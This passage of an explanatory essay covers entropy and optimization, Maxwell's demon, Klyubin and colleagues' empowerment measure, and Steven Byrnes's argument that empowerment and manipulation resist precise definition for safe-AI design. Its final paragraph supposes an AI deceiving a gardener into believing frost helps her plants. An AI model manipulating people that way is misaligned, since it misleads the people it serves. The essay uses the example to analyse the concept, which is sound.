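After the reading, the vent and the memory each have 1 bit of entropy, but it is the same bit. The total therefore stays at 1 bit throughout. In Daniel C's classification, an optimizer can:

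- release the entropy into its surroundings as waste heat;
- move it into its own memory by measuring the system; or
- use information it already shares with the system, without producing any more entropy.

A ball that comes to rest in a valley releases heat. Over the whole process, the greenhouse controller moves entropy into its memory, but if we start after the reading, it only uses information it already has. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a similar device, now called Maxwell's demon, which watches the molecules of a gas and opens a small door to let them through in only one direction. The gas becomes more orderly as the demon's memory fills up. To continue indefinitely, the demon must clear its memory, which releases entropy into its surroundings.

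Free memory therefore limits how much more the demon can do. Daniel C argues that this limit should not depend on what anyone believes about the memory, although ordinary entropy depends on a probability distribution. He proposes using the Kolmogorov complexity of the memory's contents instead of entropy. For example, if the vent has alternated between open and shut for 1,000 nights, the controller could replace its 1,000-bit record with a short program and reuse the space, which it could not do if the positions were random.

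This partly answers Garrett Baker's complaint that optimization power depends on what an observer knows. The memory's capacity is a property of the controller and doesn't depend on the choice of programming language or on which physical details are counted. But it measures only how much the controller could do and doesn't reveal its goal, since a controller could use the same free memory to shut the vent every night or to open it.

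### Empowerment as a measure of control

The passenger reading in a dry boat had an Op of 0 but could still have high empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as:

empowerment = the maximum of I(Aₙ; S)

Aₙ is a sequence of n actions, S is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. This maximum is the capacity of a communication channel. The agent is the sender, its later sensor is the receiver, and the world is the channel between them.

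In the greenhouse, suppose the controller will receive the vent's final position but has no information about its starting position. Leaving or moving the vent then has no predictable effect on what the controller will receive, so its empowerment is 0. If it has the starting position, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it has only the reading that is wrong 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.531 bits, the same as the entropy it could remove.

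Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general utility function that would not need redesigning for each task. They noticed that achieving many specific goals gives an agent more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, and money gives a person more choices. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players began to value mobility, the number of moves available to them. Empowerment includes only effects that the agent can perceive. If a person can make a particular brain cell fire but never notices any result, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might see the effect.

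Empowerment is a poor measure of how good an agent's situation is. More options often help an agent, but empowerment doesn't measure whether any of them is worth having. A person who can choose among eight seats on a sinking boat has 3 bits of empowerment, while a passenger who can't leave their seat on a ferry heading safely to harbour may have none. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in the dark and can see flashes of light it produces. If evolution favoured empowerment, the animal would keep its eyes and its flash even if they had no other use.

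### Byrnes on empowerment and manipulation

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment by imagining an agent with "free will" that can choose any sequence of actions, whatever state the world is in. The phrase is informal, and the mathematics requires only that the actions be independent of the starting state. But in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people's everyday idea of empowerment does depend on free will. He describes this idea as a person's uncaused will being able to accomplish whatever the person wants.

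People use the same idea to recognise manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the action to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. Byrnes objects that everyone's desires have earlier causes, including biology, circumstances and other people. The better an observer can predict how a person will respond to each influence, the harder it is to say which choices are the person's own.

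This matters to Byrnes because many plans for safe AI rely on empowering people without manipulating them. Even telling someone a true fact can change what they want, so a rule against changing people's desires would also forbid good advice. Byrnes doubts that empowerment or manipulation has a precise definition useful for designing such an AI.

Some readers thought this was too pessimistic. One said control theory already gives "wanting" a clear meaning, since a system can work to reduce an error without any uncaused will. Byrnes agreed that such definitions exist but said they capture only part of what people mean. Another reader argued that any general intelligence must break problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them must avoid overwriting one another's goals. If so, there may be a natural definition of non-manipulation, although the argument doesn't include one.

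Byrnes criticizes the everyday idea of empowerment, not Klyubin and colleagues' measure, which has a definite value once someone has chosen the actions, the sensor and the number of steps. But the measure does not solve the problem of manipulation. If an AI persuades a gardener that frost is good for her plants, she will open the vent, yet she still has 1 bit of empowerment because she can still see the vent and choose its position.
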